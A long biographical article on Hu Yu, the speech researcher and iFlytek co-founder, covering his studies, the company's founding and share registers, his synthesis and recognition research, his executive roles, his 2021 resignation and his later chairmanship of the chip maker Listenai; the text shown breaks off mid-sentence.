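# Hu Yu: speech researcher, iFlytek co-founder and executive

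## Student and co-founder: USTC and the start of iFlytek

Hu Yu (胡郁), who also uses the English name Max, is a Chinese speech researcher, technology executive and investor. He trained at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei and in 1999 helped found iFlytek (科大讯飞), a speech and AI company that has traded on the Shenzhen stock exchange since 2008. He was a director and vice president there until September 2021. Since then he has chaired the chip company Listenai (聆思科技), invested in start-ups and held adjunct professorships.

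His career has involved three speech technologies. Speech synthesis turns text into spoken audio. The software works out how each word sounds and where the sentence pauses, then generates a matching sound wave. Speech recognition turns speech into text, and has to cope with accents, background noise and words that sound alike. Speaker recognition identifies people by their voice, whatever words they say. A bank's phone system might use all three to check a caller's voice, turn a spoken question about a balance into text, and read out the answer. In the preliminary prospectus for its share sale, *首次公开发行股票招股意向书* (2008), iFlytek likened synthesis to an artificial mouth and recognition to an artificial ear.

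### Studies at USTC

Hu holds a USTC doctorate in signal and information processing, which deals with extracting information from sound, images and other signals, according to *Dr. Yu HU, PhD*, a profile from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The profile gives no year for the degree, but he almost certainly received it after March 2008, when iFlytek's prospectus described him as 29 years old with a USTC master's in the same subject. Neither document gives the year he entered the university or the name of his supervisor. According to the prospectus, Hong Kong admitted him as a specialist under a scheme for attracting talent from August 2005 to August 2007.

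iFlytek came out of a speech group at USTC whose senior figure was Wang Renhua (王仁华), a professor in the Department of Electronic Engineering and Information Science who also directed a laboratory for human–machine speech communication. Liu Qingfeng (刘庆峰), whose doctorate is in the same subject as Hu's, was the driving force among the students. As the journalist 张 (2026) reported in *刘庆峰对话清北学子*, Liu described those years to students in Beijing in September 2026. In 1995 he worked on a speech synthesis project that came first in a contest under the 863 Program, China's state scheme for funding applied research. He built the competition system himself, and in his first year as a graduate student he led a project team of more than twenty. He had planned to go abroad, but he stayed and started a company because leaving would have meant dropping the work, and he wanted to make Chinese speech technology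 the best in the world.

### Two companies in one year

iFlytek has two possible birthdays. On 9 June 1999 three companies and nine individuals registered a predecessor in Anhui province, Guigu Tianyin (硅谷天音), with capital of 3 million yuan. iFlytek's prospectus has the full list of shareholders. A computer company from Fujian held the most, 29.5%; USTC's commercial arm held 14%, Liu 12.5% and Wang 8%. Hu held nothing.

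In October, Liu bought out the Fujian company and took over shares from three of the individuals, bringing his stake to 55%. On 8 November, he agreed to transfer about half of this stake to USTC's commercial arm and 20 people, including Hu. Hu received 22,500 yuan of capital, or 0.75% of the company.

iFlytek proper followed on 30 December 1999, with capital of 60 million yuan. Three companies that the state owned or controlled pledged 10.2 million yuan each in cash and took 51% between them. Guigu Tianyin's shareholders contributed their whole company for the other 49%. Its books showed net assets of about 3 million yuan, but an appraiser put them at 29.4 million, and technology accounted for practically all of the increase. Hu's 22,500 yuan of capital became 220,500 yuan in the new company, although his percentage fell to 0.36%.

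It is not entirely clear what that technology was. iFlytek listed it as an e-mail system called AnyWhere, a product called Changyan 2000 and a two-dimensional barcode technology. *首次公开发行社会公众股（A 股）并上市之律师工作报告* (2008), the report on the listing by the company's lawyers, Tianhe Law Office, describes the science ministry's 2003 letter as approving the same sum, 26.4 million yuan, for a "KD series" of Chinese speech synthesis technology. The second description fits a company from a speech laboratory better, but neither filing explains the difference.

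Judging by his age in the prospectus, Hu was 20 or 21 at the time and very likely still a student. There is little evidence of what he did in the first years. iFlytek called him a core member of its synthesis and recognition work, and credited him with a share in a provincial science prize in 2001 and a national one in 2002. Wang and Liu list prizes of the same name and year, as first and second recipients. The company's speech software began with Mandarin synthesis alone and added recognition later. Together, these details suggest that Hu was working on synthesis within about two years of the founding, in a team that Wang and Liu led, but they do not show which parts of the system were his.

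### Losses, then a listing

Liu had expected the company to make money within two or three years, but by his account in 张's report, it lost money for five years in a row, until business improved in 2004. During that time, he recalled, the founders kept asking whether speech is a natural way for people to interact and whether their technology could be the best. As long as both answers were yes, they thought profit was a matter of time.

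The filings support his account as far as they go. iFlytek acknowledged that it was losing money when shares changed hands in late 2000 and still was at the end of 2001. Reaching five loss-making years before 2004 requires counting the part-year of 1999. For 2004, Tianhe Law Office recorded a profit of 1.06 million yuan on revenue of 104 million, using the stricter measure required by the listing rules (the lower of net profit with and without one-off items). That is a margin of about 1%, so iFlytek's results had improved, but the company was not yet prospering.

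Outside investment kept the company going. In 2001 Legend Capital, the investment arm of the computer group Legend (later Lenovo), paid 25.3 million yuan for new shares, more than three yuan for each yuan of registered capital. Intel's Chinese subsidiary bought a small stake for 4.3 million yuan soon afterwards and sold it to Liu and Wang in 2004 for the same amount. In June 2003 Tang Hao, a shareholder in December 1999, agreed to sell his holding to Liu for about 0.21 yuan per yuan of capital. Other small shareholders were getting 1.20 to 1.60 yuan around that time, so Tang's price doesn't show what the company was worth. The prospectus gives no reason for the low price.

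iFlytek's revenue fell by a fifth in 2005, to 82 million yuan, but reached 206 million in 2007, when the company reported a net profit of 53.6 million. One-off items, mostly government research grants, made up 52% of profit in 2005 and 15% in 2007. In April 2008 the company published its pricing notice, *首次公开发行股票初步询价结果及定价公告* (2008), which offered 26.8 million new shares at 12.66 yuan each, or about 339 million yuan before costs. In May it published *首次公开发行股票上市公告书* (2008), which announced that trading would begin in Shenzhen.

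Hu's own stake grew over the same period because he kept buying shares. The table compares it with the stakes of Liu and Jiang Tao (江涛). Jiang also received his first shares in November 1999, and iFlytek's *2020 年年度报告* (2021), the annual report for 2020, lists him as company secretary.

| Date | Hu Yu | Jiang Tao | Liu Qingfeng |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1999 (Guigu Tianyin founded) | none | none | 12.5% |
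| November 1999 | 0.75% | 1.5% | 28% |
| 30 December 1999 (iFlytek founded) | 0.36% | 0.74% | 13.72% |
| December 2000 | 0.49% | 0.74% | 10.32% |
| August 2005 | 0.68% | 0.62% | 9.09% |
| December 2006 | 0.96% | 0.74% | 9.47% |

Hu bought shares from colleagues three times after the founding, the last two times for less than outsiders were paying. In December 2000 he bought from Liu at face value. In June 2005 he bought from Liu again at 1.68 yuan per yuan of capital, while a venture fund was paying 3.27 for new shares. In late 2006 he paid 2.57 to Wu Xiaoru (吴晓如), a vice president who had just bought large blocks at auction from two state-controlled shareholders and was reselling shares to colleagues at roughly cost.

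The three purchases cost Hu 949,200 yuan in all. At the 2008 offer price, his 774,400 shares were worth about 9.8 million yuan, but he had promised not to sell any for three years. iFlytek described share ownership among managers and engineers as a way to tie them to the company, and Hu's growing stake seems to be an example.

### What "co-founder" means here

Sources use different labels for iFlytek's founders. Encyclopedia entries on the company name only Liu as its founder. HKUST calls Hu a co-founder, while university profiles call Jiang a founding member, although he started with twice Hu's stake. No rule determines who gets which label, so it is sensible to consider whether Hu fits each of the possible meanings of "founder".

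Hu was legally a "promoter" (发起人) of iFlytek in 2007, but this does not show whether he co-founded the company in 1999. The term is the closest that Chinese company law has to "co-founder", and it refers to the parties who establish a joint-stock company. When iFlytek converted to that form in April 2007, its 42 promoters were all of its shareholders at the time, eight companies and 34 people. Two of the largest individual shareholders, He Xinping and Li Shaowu, had bought in only months before and held no post at the company.

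Share registers from 1999 are better evidence, but whether they show Hu as a founding shareholder depends on when iFlytek was founded, because he is missing from the June list and present on the December one. The Anhui registration authority originally processed iFlytek's registration as a change to Guigu Tianyin, as if the two were one company. In August 2007 it clarified that iFlytek was a new company, founded on 30 December 1999, and that Guigu Tianyin had ceased to exist the same day. On that reading, Hu is a founding shareholder in the strict sense, as are 21 other individuals, seven of whom had sold all their shares by the end of 2006.

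One could also ask who did the work. In July 2003, 14 of the 22 signed an agreement to vote as a bloc, which made them the company's joint controllers under Chinese securities rules. Tianhe Law Office wrote that the great majority of these 14, including Hu, had been on the founding staff, but did not name the exceptions. It also named five of them as the main core technical staff: Liu, Wang, Hu, Wu Xiaoru and Chen Tao (陈涛). This is the best support for Hu's claim because it comes from lawyers with a duty to check, not from a biography. Still, it describes a group and dates from more than eight years after the founding.

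Hu did not run the company in those years. Wang chaired it and Liu was its president from the start. At the time of the listing, Hu was deputy head of its research institute and was neither a director nor a vice president. He was one of the company's 14 controllers, but their agreement let Liu cast the votes of the other 13 at shareholders' meetings. A member who attended in person could vote only with Liu's consent and in line with him; otherwise the vote was void.

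Hu can therefore fairly be called a co-founder if the term means an early member of the technical team who owned shares on the day iFlytek was founded, but not if it means someone who conceived the company, raised its first capital or led it. Jiang also owned shares that day, and nothing in the 1999 registers supports calling one man a co-founder and the other a founding member. The entries that credit Liu alone omit Wang as well as Hu, and Wang's omission is harder to defend. He was a shareholder from June 1999, held the second-largest individual stake that December and chaired the company from its first day.

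## Researcher: speech synthesis, speech recognition and the contests his teams entered

Hu says iFlytek's research first made machines speak, then made them understand speech. He gave this account to the news site Guiyang Net in November 2023, at a forum on the philosopher Wang Yangming, so it is only a rough outline. But the papers discussed below follow the same order, with synthesis in 2009 and 2011 and recognition in 2015.

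Hu was deputy head of iFlytek's research institute when the company listed in 2008. HKUST credits him with leading the research teams but gives no title or dates, so it is uncertain when he took charge of the institute. In December 2015 he still gave iFlytek Research as his address. By then its researchers were working on speech recognition and models that predict the next word in a text, as well as synthesis.

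### Synthesis: choosing the right recording

The Edinburgh speech researcher Simon King explained in *Measuring a decade of progress in Text-to-Speech* (2014) that engineers in the 2000s had two good ways to build a synthetic voice. Unit selection cuts recorded speech into fragments and joins them into new sentences. The statistical method trains a model on the recordings and generates the sound from scratch. Listeners consistently found unit selection more natural but understood the statistical voices better. A hybrid system uses a statistical model to work out what each sound should be like in its context, then looks for recorded fragments that match.

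Hu co-wrote a paper on a method of this kind in 2009 with Wang Renhua, Dai Lirong (戴礼荣) and Ling Zhenhua (凌震华), all of USTC's iFlytek speech laboratory. Their software first measures several acoustic features of the recordings and trains a statistical model for each. Given a new sentence, it picks the sequence of fragments that is most probable under the models and joins them. Suppose a model represents a syllable's pitch as a bell curve with a mean of 200 hertz and a standard deviation of 10. A fragment at 205 hertz is then about 80 times as probable as one at 230, so the software will choose the first unless other features make it less probable overall.

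Older unit-selection systems needed experts to tune the matching rules by ear. The four authors reported that their more automated method reduced this dependence. King thought that good hand-tuning could still beat most rules learned from data, because it uses human judgement of the sound. But he called the series of entries from USTC and iFlytek strong evidence that the hybrid approach works. The first hybrid in the contest he was reviewing came from Carnegie Mellon University in 2006.

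### Fourteen first prizes

The Blizzard Challenge is an international test of synthetic voices that began in 2005. According to HKUST, Hu led his teams to fourteen consecutive first prizes in it.

The Blizzard Challenge organisers give every team the same recordings, a few months to build a voice and then a set of new sentences to synthesise. Listeners score the results online. *The Blizzard Challenge 2009* (King and Karaiskos, 2009) reports that 19 teams took part that year and 424 people completed all or part of the English test. Listeners rated each voice from 1 to 5 for naturalness, and again for similarity to the original speaker. To measure intelligibility, the organisers had listeners type out nonsense sentences, whose words they could not guess, and counted the mistakes.

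The published results identify systems by letter, and USTC's that year must have been S. Lu, Ling and colleagues (2009) wrote in *The USTC System for Blizzard Challenge 2009* that the university had entered every English task. Only S and U entered the dialogue task, and U skipped several others.

On the main English task, which provided about 15 hours of recordings, system S averaged 4.2 for naturalness, against 4.9 for the human speaker and 3.8 for the next system, K. However, King and Karaiskos found no statistically significant difference between S and K, although both were better than the other synthesis systems. An error in the test scripts left S with 163 ratings, compared with 457 for K. S's ratings seem to cover only news sentences, whereas K's include conversational ones, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.

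S matched the human speaker for intelligibility on that task, but the tests found no clear difference between it and six other systems. On a second task, with about an hour of recordings, S averaged 3.7 and K 3.6, and again no system was clearly ahead. When teams had only 100 sentences to learn from, listeners found all the voices unnatural, and two other systems did slightly better than S. USTC did not enter the Mandarin tasks, for which iFlytek had supplied the recordings.

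USTC had the highest average on the main English task in the 2009 Blizzard Challenge, but this did not earn it a prize. King and Karaiskos described the challenges as "scientific research exercises, not competitions", and warned readers not to treat the order of systems in their charts as a ranking. Five years later, King repeated that Blizzard has no winners or losers. The claims of victory come from the teams, which may publish their own results.

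The university's report on the 2014 challenge illustrates how such a claim can arise. The test covered five Indian languages, each scored on five measures, for 25 items in all. USTC reported first place on 11 and concluded that its system was the best overall. That may be a fair reading, but it relies on the entrant's own way of adding up the scores, and USTC did not claim first place on the other 14 items.

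Hu's part in the run is also smaller than his biography suggests. The Blizzard Challenge began in 2005, so fourteen straight annual wins would have to continue until at least 2018. Hu was seventh of nine authors on USTC's 2009 system paper and sixth of seven on the paper in the proceedings held by the ISCA Archive (2011). He is not listed on *The USTC System for Blizzard Challenge 2012* (Ling, Xia and colleagues, 2012), which describes the next entry. *The USTC System for Blizzard Challenge 2018* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) lists Hu Yajun, a different person, but not Hu Yu. Ling and Dai are listed on all four papers. Hu may have overseen iFlytek's share of the work in the later years, but the papers do not show it, and Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, credits the fourteen titles to the company.

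The roles of entrant and organiser overlapped somewhat. In its *Blizzard Challenge 2010 Rules* (2010), SynSIG asked each team to supply at least ten speech experts as listeners. iFlytek supplied recordings for the 2020 challenge, according to CSTR's *iFlytek Co., Ltd. release of audio recordings for Blizzard 2020* (2020), and Ling co-wrote the summary of the results with King, according to the ISCA Archive (2020). But because every team was asked to find listeners, this is unlikely to explain one team's years of good results. King's praise for the USTC and iFlytek entries supports Hu's biography better than the count of prizes does, because it comes from an organiser.

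### Recognition: a memory without a loop

Hu told Guiyang Net that speech recognition was very hard to improve, that iFlytek invested more in it after learning about academic research, and that in 2010 the company was the first to break through. He did not say what the breakthrough was or whom iFlytek had beaten. He may have meant deep neural networks, which speech researchers were starting to adopt around then. Hu is the only source for the date and for the claim that iFlytek was first.

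The evidence for a later piece of work is much firmer. *Feedforward Sequential Memory Networks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2015) presented a new type of neural network for recognising speech, and Hu was the last of its six authors.

The network addresses the problem of interpreting each sound in light of the sounds around it. A recurrent network does this with a loop that feeds its internal state at each moment into its state at the next. This works, but training is slow because the calculation must proceed through the recording step by step. Training can also fail, because the signal that corrects the network's errors may shrink to nothing or grow out of control as it travels back through many steps.

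Zhang and colleagues removed the loop and added a "memory block" to an ordinary layered network. At each step, the block takes a weighted sum of a layer's current output, called its hidden state, and its previous ones:

h̃ₜ = a₀hₜ + a₁hₜ₋₁ + a₂hₜ₋₂ + … + a_N hₜ₋N

Here hₜ is the hidden state at step t, h̃ₜ is the output of the memory block, and N is the number of steps it looks back. The network learns the weights a₀ to a_N in training. For a layer with a single unit, a block that looks back two steps and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the calculation might go like this:

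| Step | Hidden state | Output of the memory block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.1 |

At step 3 the hidden state has dropped to 1, but the block's output is still 2.1 because it includes part of the 4 from step 2. At step 4 the value from step 1 drops out of the sum. The next layer receives both the hidden state and the block's output. None of the block's outputs depends on its earlier outputs, so a graphics processor can calculate all the steps at once as a matrix multiplication.

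The idea comes from signal processing, where a long enough filter without feedback can closely approximate one with feedback. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that recurrent networks are not simple linear filters, so the similarity gave them reason to expect the design to work but did not prove that it would.

For speech, they extended the block to use later steps as well as earlier ones, and allowed each unit in a layer to have its own weights instead of sharing one set. Covering 50 steps in each direction takes 101 shared weights per layer, or about 207,000 if each of 2,048 units has its own.

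They trained the networks on 309 hours of English telephone conversations from the Switchboard collection and 20 hours from Call Home. They tested the networks on 1,831 utterances and measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken.

| Network | Hours per training epoch | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, older type of unit | 5.0 | 15.6% |
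| Ordinary network, newer type of unit | 4.8 | 14.6% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 9.4 | 14.2% |
| Recurrent in both directions (BLSTM) | 22.6 | 13.5% |
| Memory blocks, shared weights | 6.7 | 14.2% |
| Memory blocks, separate weights | 7.1 | 13.2% |

The gain in speed is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. Each training epoch took less than a third as long as it did for the best recurrent network, but the error rate was only 0.3 percentage points lower. Zhang and colleagues tried five combinations of looking back and looking ahead, with error rates from 13.2% to 13.7%, and used the best one in the comparison. They appear to have chosen it using the test data, which could account for much of the small gap in accuracy.

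A network with memory blocks also needs only a short delay, while one that processes speech in both directions has to wait for the speaker to finish. With a lookahead of just 10 steps, the error rate was 13.7%, close to the best result.

The same blocks also helped predict the next word in a text. Researchers measure this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. On text from Wikipedia, the new network scored 90, compared with 112 for a simple recurrent network. On a smaller collection, it narrowly beat the authors' own LSTM, although they noted that other groups had achieved much lower perplexities with an extra training technique and days of computing.

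One variant in the paper used a method called attention to set new weights for each moment. In a separate comparison, its error rate was 15.3%, against 13.8% with fixed weights. But transformers and related networks that rely on attention have since largely replaced the paper's design in speech recognition.

### What the author lists show

The head of a laboratory is often, though not always, listed last on a paper, which would fit Hu in 2015. He was also listed last on the 2009 synthesis paper, but there Wang, the senior professor, was listed first.

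Hu probably did not invent the memory block. An earlier version of the 2015 work, *Feedforward Sequential Memory Neural Networks without Recurrent Feedback* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2015), described the block and tested it on text. Hu was not among its four authors. He and Liu Cong, also of iFlytek, joined them on the December paper, which extended the method to speech. Hu may have directed the speech experiments or provided the resources for them. The lead author, Zhang Shiliang of USTC, did the work as an intern at iFlytek Research.

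HKUST credits Hu with more than 70 papers and more than 200 patent filings. These figures are hard to assess without a list, particularly because many researchers share his name in English. The patent figure counts applications, not granted patents, and neither figure distinguishes work he led from work he contributed to.

### Five first places at NIST

HKUST also credits Hu's teams with five consecutive first places in the speaker recognition evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the basic task, as NIST defined it in its 2010 plan, a system receives samples of a person's voice and must judge whether the same person is speaking in a separate recording of conversation.

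A speaker-recognition system can miss the right speaker or accept the wrong one. Suppose a test has 100 recordings with the right speaker and 900 without. A system that misses 5 of the 100 and accepts 18 of the 900 has a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Making the system stricter lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate. Evaluators therefore combine the two rates into a single score, and the ranking of the entrants can depend on how much weight each error carries.

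A team's ranking can also depend on the test. NIST's 2012 evaluation used recordings of 1,918 target speakers and had nine tests, one of them designated the core test. A team could come first on one of the nine but not on the core test. Hu's profile does not include the years or tests behind the five first places, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

NIST has also discouraged the use of its results for publicity. Teams run their own systems and send in the output, which NIST scores without testing the systems independently. It has warned against using the results to decide which commercial products are best. For a speaker recognition challenge it opened in 2020, NIST let entrants publish the unaltered leaderboard but barred them from advertising their rank or claiming to have won. A "first place" is therefore the entrant's own description, even where the scores are NIST's. Earlier contests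 may have had different terms, so the 2020 rule does not show that iFlytek broke any in those years.

### The exam robot and the national laboratory

Hu's most prominent role in state research was in the 863 Program. Wang (2021) reported on a lecture Hu gave in September 2021 in *AI expert shares insights with UIC students and staff*, and called him chief expert of the programme's key project on "human intelligence". This was almost certainly the project on human-like intelligence whose goal was to build a machine that could pass the gaokao, China's university entrance exam.

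iFlytek wanted the machine to beat 80% of candidates, as The Jakarta Post (2015) reported from a product launch in Beijing. Liu Qingfeng said there that a machine's memory made it easy to pass, but that beating 80% was difficult because it meant qualifying for a key university. The exam was a test of language and reasoning as much as knowledge. To solve a puzzle about chickens and rabbits in a cage, for example, the machine has to know how many legs each animal has, which the question does not tell it.

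The science ministry approved the project in 2015, and the team planned to enter the machine for the 2017 exam in Chinese, mathematics and a combined humanities paper. Li (2016), a reporter for the state news agency Xinhua, wrote that the machine would work in a closed room with no outside network, watched by notaries, and print its answers during the same hours as the human candidates. A Chengdu company, Zhunxingyun Xue (准星云学), was responsible for mathematics, and Fu Hongguang (符红光) of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China led development. Its software had scored 115 out of 150 in trials on recent Beijing papers. The team hoped to reach the standard of Peking and Tsinghua universities by 2020.

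The project seems to have fallen behind that schedule. In August 2018, more than a year after the planned exam, Cheng (2018) wrote in *iFLYTEK* that iFlytek was leading the project and still described a top-tier admission score as its goal. The trial score in mathematics shows progress in one subject, but not that the machine ever met the target across all three.

Wang also listed Hu as executive director of the National Engineering Laboratory for Speech and Language Information Processing, but did not say when he was appointed. USTC and iFlytek founded the laboratory jointly, and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, approved it in June 2011. It grew out of the USTC iFlytek speech laboratory, which Hu gave as his address on the 2009 synthesis paper. On the 2015 recognition paper, Zhang Shiliang and Dai gave the national laboratory as their address,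 while Hu gave iFlytek Research, so his post at the laboratory did not make it his main research base.

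## Executive: his posts at iFlytek and his resignation in 2021

Hu rose to iFlytek's board and senior management after the company went public in 2008. iFlytek's annual report for 2020 lists him as "director, vice president" (董事、副总裁), with a term from 10 January 2014 to 9 January 2023. He resigned from both posts in September 2021, about 15 months early.

The 2014 date probably marks only the start of his board seat. iFlytek gives one start date per person, even for those with two posts. Wu Xiaoru's is April 2010, although he was already a vice president in 2006. Hu may also have become a vice president before he joined the board.

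### Director, vice president and division head

Shareholders of a listed Chinese company elect its board of directors, which decides major matters and appoints the senior managers. When Hu and another director, Chen Tao, resigned, iFlytek called a shareholder meeting for 13 October 2021 to fill their seats. According to its notice, *关于召开 2021 年第二次临时股东大会的通知* (2021), each share carried two votes, one for each seat, and a shareholder could give both to the same candidate. The only candidates for the two seats were Jiang Tao and the chief financial officer, Duan Dawei (段大为).

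A vice president is a senior manager and need not be a director. After vice president Du Lan (杜兰) resigned in 2023, iFlytek's president nominated a new vice president and the board appointed him.

It is unclear when Hu took over the consumer business group, one of the company's large divisions, because annual reports do not consistently cover internal jobs such as business group head. In the 2020 report, Nie Xiaolin's (聂小林) biography includes his role in the education business group, but Hu's includes no consumer role.

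| Post | Who fills it | Hu's time in it |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Shareholders | January 2014 to September 2021 |
| Vice president | Board, on the president's nomination | Start unconfirmed, until September 2021 |
| Head of the consumer business group | Management | Start unconfirmed, until March 2019 |
| Head of the consumer strategy committee | Management | From March 2019 |

When the 2020 report came out, Hu was also chairman or executive director of nine other companies, most of which had "iFlytek" in their names. In a small Chinese company, an executive director (执行董事) takes the place of a board. The title does not imply any particular rank at the parent company.

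### Was he "executive president"?

iFlytek's filings do not support "executive president" as a formal office, although HKUST describes Hu as a former executive president of the company. Liu Qingfeng was both chairman and president in 2020, and Wu had become president by the time the annual report appeared in April 2021. When a new board took office in January 2023, iFlytek's independent directors approved the appointment of one president and four vice presidents, none with "senior" or "executive" in their titles.

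Other sources often give iFlytek executives grander titles than the company's filings do. The World Economic Forum's *Jiang Tao*, a short profile, calls Jiang a senior vice president, while the filings call him a vice president. A 2022 Peking University case study of iFlytek calls Li Chuangang (李传刚), a manager in the consumer business group, a vice president of the company, but he is not among the vice presidents in the 2020 annual report or the 2023 appointments.

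"Executive president", "senior vice president" and "rotating president" could all have been working titles of this kind, perhaps with real authority. The only management title the filings confirm for Hu is vice president.

### The consumer products

HKUST credits Hu's leadership with a voice input method, translators, recording pens, electronic notebooks and earphones. There is good evidence that he ran the division responsible for consumer products, but little evidence of which decisions he made about them.

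The division was a significant part of iFlytek, though not its core. In 2019, the year Hu stopped managing it, smart hardware and mobile internet products brought in 1.12 billion yuan, or 11% of the company's revenue. Until a reorganisation in 2020, the division also handled business with telecoms operators, which brought in another 983 million yuan. Together, the three made up about 21% of revenue.

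A voice input method is software that lets people enter Chinese characters on a phone or computer by speaking instead of typing. HKUST says iFlytek's has more than 100 million users a month and was the first in the world for Chinese speech, though the claim to be first is unconfirmed. Hu's research makes it plausible that he contributed to the underlying technology, but iFlytek does not credit any individual with the product in its 2020 report, which describes a version that handles 23 dialects.

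HKUST gives Hu more personal credit for translators, saying he "pioneered the invention" of a portable device that translates between Chinese, including several dialects, and 33 other languages. It gives no date, patent or list of colleagues with which to check this. Some later models came out after he stopped managing the division. In 2020, iFlytek introduced a pen that scans and translates printed words. A two-screen translator for business conversations followed in the first half of 2021, according to the company's half-year report, *2021 年半年度报告* (2021).

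Li, rather than Hu, seems to have run the day-to-day work on the recording pen, which records speech, filters out noise and turns the words into text as people talk. According to the Peking University case study, Li brought it to market. He joined iFlytek in 2018, having run LG's phone business in China and co-founded a company that made a smart speaker with a screen. The first pens in the SR series went on sale in May 2019, two months after Hu gave up the division. Development must have begun earlier, so Hu may well have approved the project.

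Hu's clearest formal link to a product is to Tingjian (听见), iFlytek's transcription and meeting service. From March 2016 he was executive director of Anhui Tingjian, which shares the service's name. This suggests that he had authority over the service, but not that he designed it.

### March 2019: from manager to strategist

In March 2019 Hu stopped managing iFlytek's consumer business group and became head of its consumer strategy committee, according to Huaan Securities' note on iFlytek of 27 September 2021. At the same time, Chen moved from managing the smart city business group to heading a committee on strategy and operations.

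Huaan gave no reason for the changes. Two executives moved together, so a general reorganisation seems more likely than a response to Hu's performance. In a September 2021 note, Kaiyuan Securities dated a new iFlytek strategy to 2019, with education, healthcare and cities as its main markets. The moves may have been part of that strategy.

Hu kept his board seat and vice presidency, but his job may have become smaller. iFlytek paid him 2 million yuan before tax in 2020, the least of the seven people it listed as vice presidents, while the others received 2.2 to 3.5 million. The company says it sets executive pay partly by responsibilities, so his lower pay would fit a reduced role. But pay is weak evidence of this, since Liu was due 49 million yuan under the company's formula and chose to take 6.3 million.

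### The resignation

iFlytek announced on Sunday 26 September 2021 that Hu and Chen were leaving, in a notice titled 关于董事、副总裁辞职暨补选非独立董事的公告 ("Notice on the resignation of directors and vice presidents and the by-election of non-independent directors"). As Huaan summarised it, both men gave up their board seats, vice presidencies, places on board committees and posts at subsidiaries included in iFlytek's consolidated accounts. The stated reason was the need to build a more complete AI industry ecosystem.

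Their next jobs fit that explanation. Hu became chairman of Listenai, one of iFlytek's partners, and Chen became vice chairman of Yanzhi Technology (言知科技), a Liu-controlled company that backs AI start-ups. The official reason for their departures may be incomplete, but nothing in the filings contradicts it.

Hu's resignation did not cover Anhui Xunfei Zhiyue, a company with iFlytek's name that he had chaired since 2017. iFlytek lost control of Zhiyue in the first half of 2021 and removed it from the consolidated accounts, so leaving iFlytek's subsidiaries did not require him to leave Zhiyue.

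Huaan expected no harm to the business. It argued that neither man had managed his old division for two years, that both divisions had stayed healthy and that iFlytek had enough capable people. This is reasonable for daily operations, but Huaan didn't address what Hu contributed to strategy. Hardware revenue rose 41% in the first half of 2021, to 426 million yuan, mainly because of recording pens and similar devices. Others had been running Hu's old division for about two years by then, which weakens his claim to that success.

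Later results do not show whether Huaan was right, because many things besides the departure of two executives could explain them. In the first half of 2022, revenue rose 27% from a year earlier to 8.02 billion yuan, according to iFlytek's half-year summary (2023). Net profit fell by a third to 278 million yuan, but excluding one-off items it rose by a third. In the first half of 2023, revenue fell by 2% and net profit by 74%.

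### His shares

Hu sold 3.6 million iFlytek shares in 2020, about 21% of his holding. At the end of the year he owned 13.4 million, or 0.6% of the company. Six other directors and executives also sold shares that year, so Hu's selling was not necessarily a sign that he planned to leave.

Directors and senior managers may sell no more than a quarter of their shares in a year, and none in the six months after they leave. iFlytek stated both limits in the share incentive plan it announced on the day Hu resigned, which the newspaper 中国证券报 (2021) printed the next day. If Hu kept to these limits, he still had at least 10.1 million shares when he left. At the latest closing price of 53.10 yuan, 10.1 to 13.4 million shares were worth 534 to 712 million yuan.

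Executives who leave before their term ends remain subject to the yearly limit on share sales until six months after the term was due to end, as iFlytek explained when Du Lan left early in 2023. By the same rule, Hu could sell no shares until late March 2022 and no more than a quarter of his holding a year until July 2023. It is unconfirmed whether he sold any shares after 2020.

### The 150 billion yuan claim

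HKUST's profile also says that Hu "grew the market value of the company" to 150 billion yuan. Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. iFlytek's share price peaked at 68.50 yuan in the year before Hu left. The number of shares rose from 2.225 billion to 2.301 billion in July 2021, mainly because iFlytek issued 76.4 million new shares.

| Basis | Share price (yuan) | Shares (billion) | Market value (billion yuan) |
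|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month high, before the share issue | 68.50 | 2.225 | 152.4 |
| 12-month high, after the share issue | 68.50 | 2.301 | 157.6 |
| 24 September 2021 | 53.10 | 2.301 | 122.2 |

The figure of 150 billion is therefore accurate as a peak, whichever number of shares applied that day. By 24 September, the last trading day before Hu's resignation was announced, the company was worth about a fifth less, so his resignation did not cause that fall.

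The word "grew" is harder to defend. A share price reflects investors' expectations of the whole company, as well as their mood and the wider market. In the same 12 months, iFlytek's shares traded as low as 33.93 yuan, which valued the company at about 75 billion yuan. Its value varied by a factor of two within a year, while Hu was not running a division.

Market value also rises when a company sells new shares. iFlytek raised 2.55 billion yuan from the July 2021 issue, at 33.38 yuan a share. At September's price, those shares made up 4.1 billion yuan of its market value.

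iFlytek did grow over the longer term, from a value of roughly 1.4 billion yuan at the 2008 offer price. But there is no sound way to work out how much of the 150 billion was due to Hu, because he shared responsibility for the growth with Liu, who led the company throughout, and with the heads of other divisions. In 2020, education products and services alone brought in 4.02 billion yuan, more than three times as much as consumer hardware and mobile internet products combined.

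## After iFlytek: chip company chairman, investor and professor

Listenai, the company Hu went on to chair, is based in Anhui and designs AI chips for household appliances and other devices.

### What the chips do

A typical smart speaker records a question and sends it to a distant server, which works out what the words mean. Listenai's chips do some or all of that work inside the device. As 程 (2026) explained in *WAIC现场直击*, this avoids network delays and the cost of sending data, and helps protect private data.

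The CSK6 series combines three processors on one chip, according to *【聆思CSK6 视觉AI开发套件试用】人脸识别和 tflite-micro 语音识别推理实验* (SunnyCase, 2022). In chips of this kind, a microcontroller usually runs the product's control program, a signal processor cleans up the sound, and a neural processing unit (NPU) runs the neural networks. The CSK6 can perform 128 billion operations a second and accepts pictures from a small camera. SunnyCase, a developer who received a kit through a trial that Listenai helped to organise, tried both face and speech recognition on it.

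Suppose someone tells a cooker hood to turn its fan up while the fan is running and the hood is playing a spoken message. Listenai's sales slides, which are undated but seem to come from about 2020, set out the steps:

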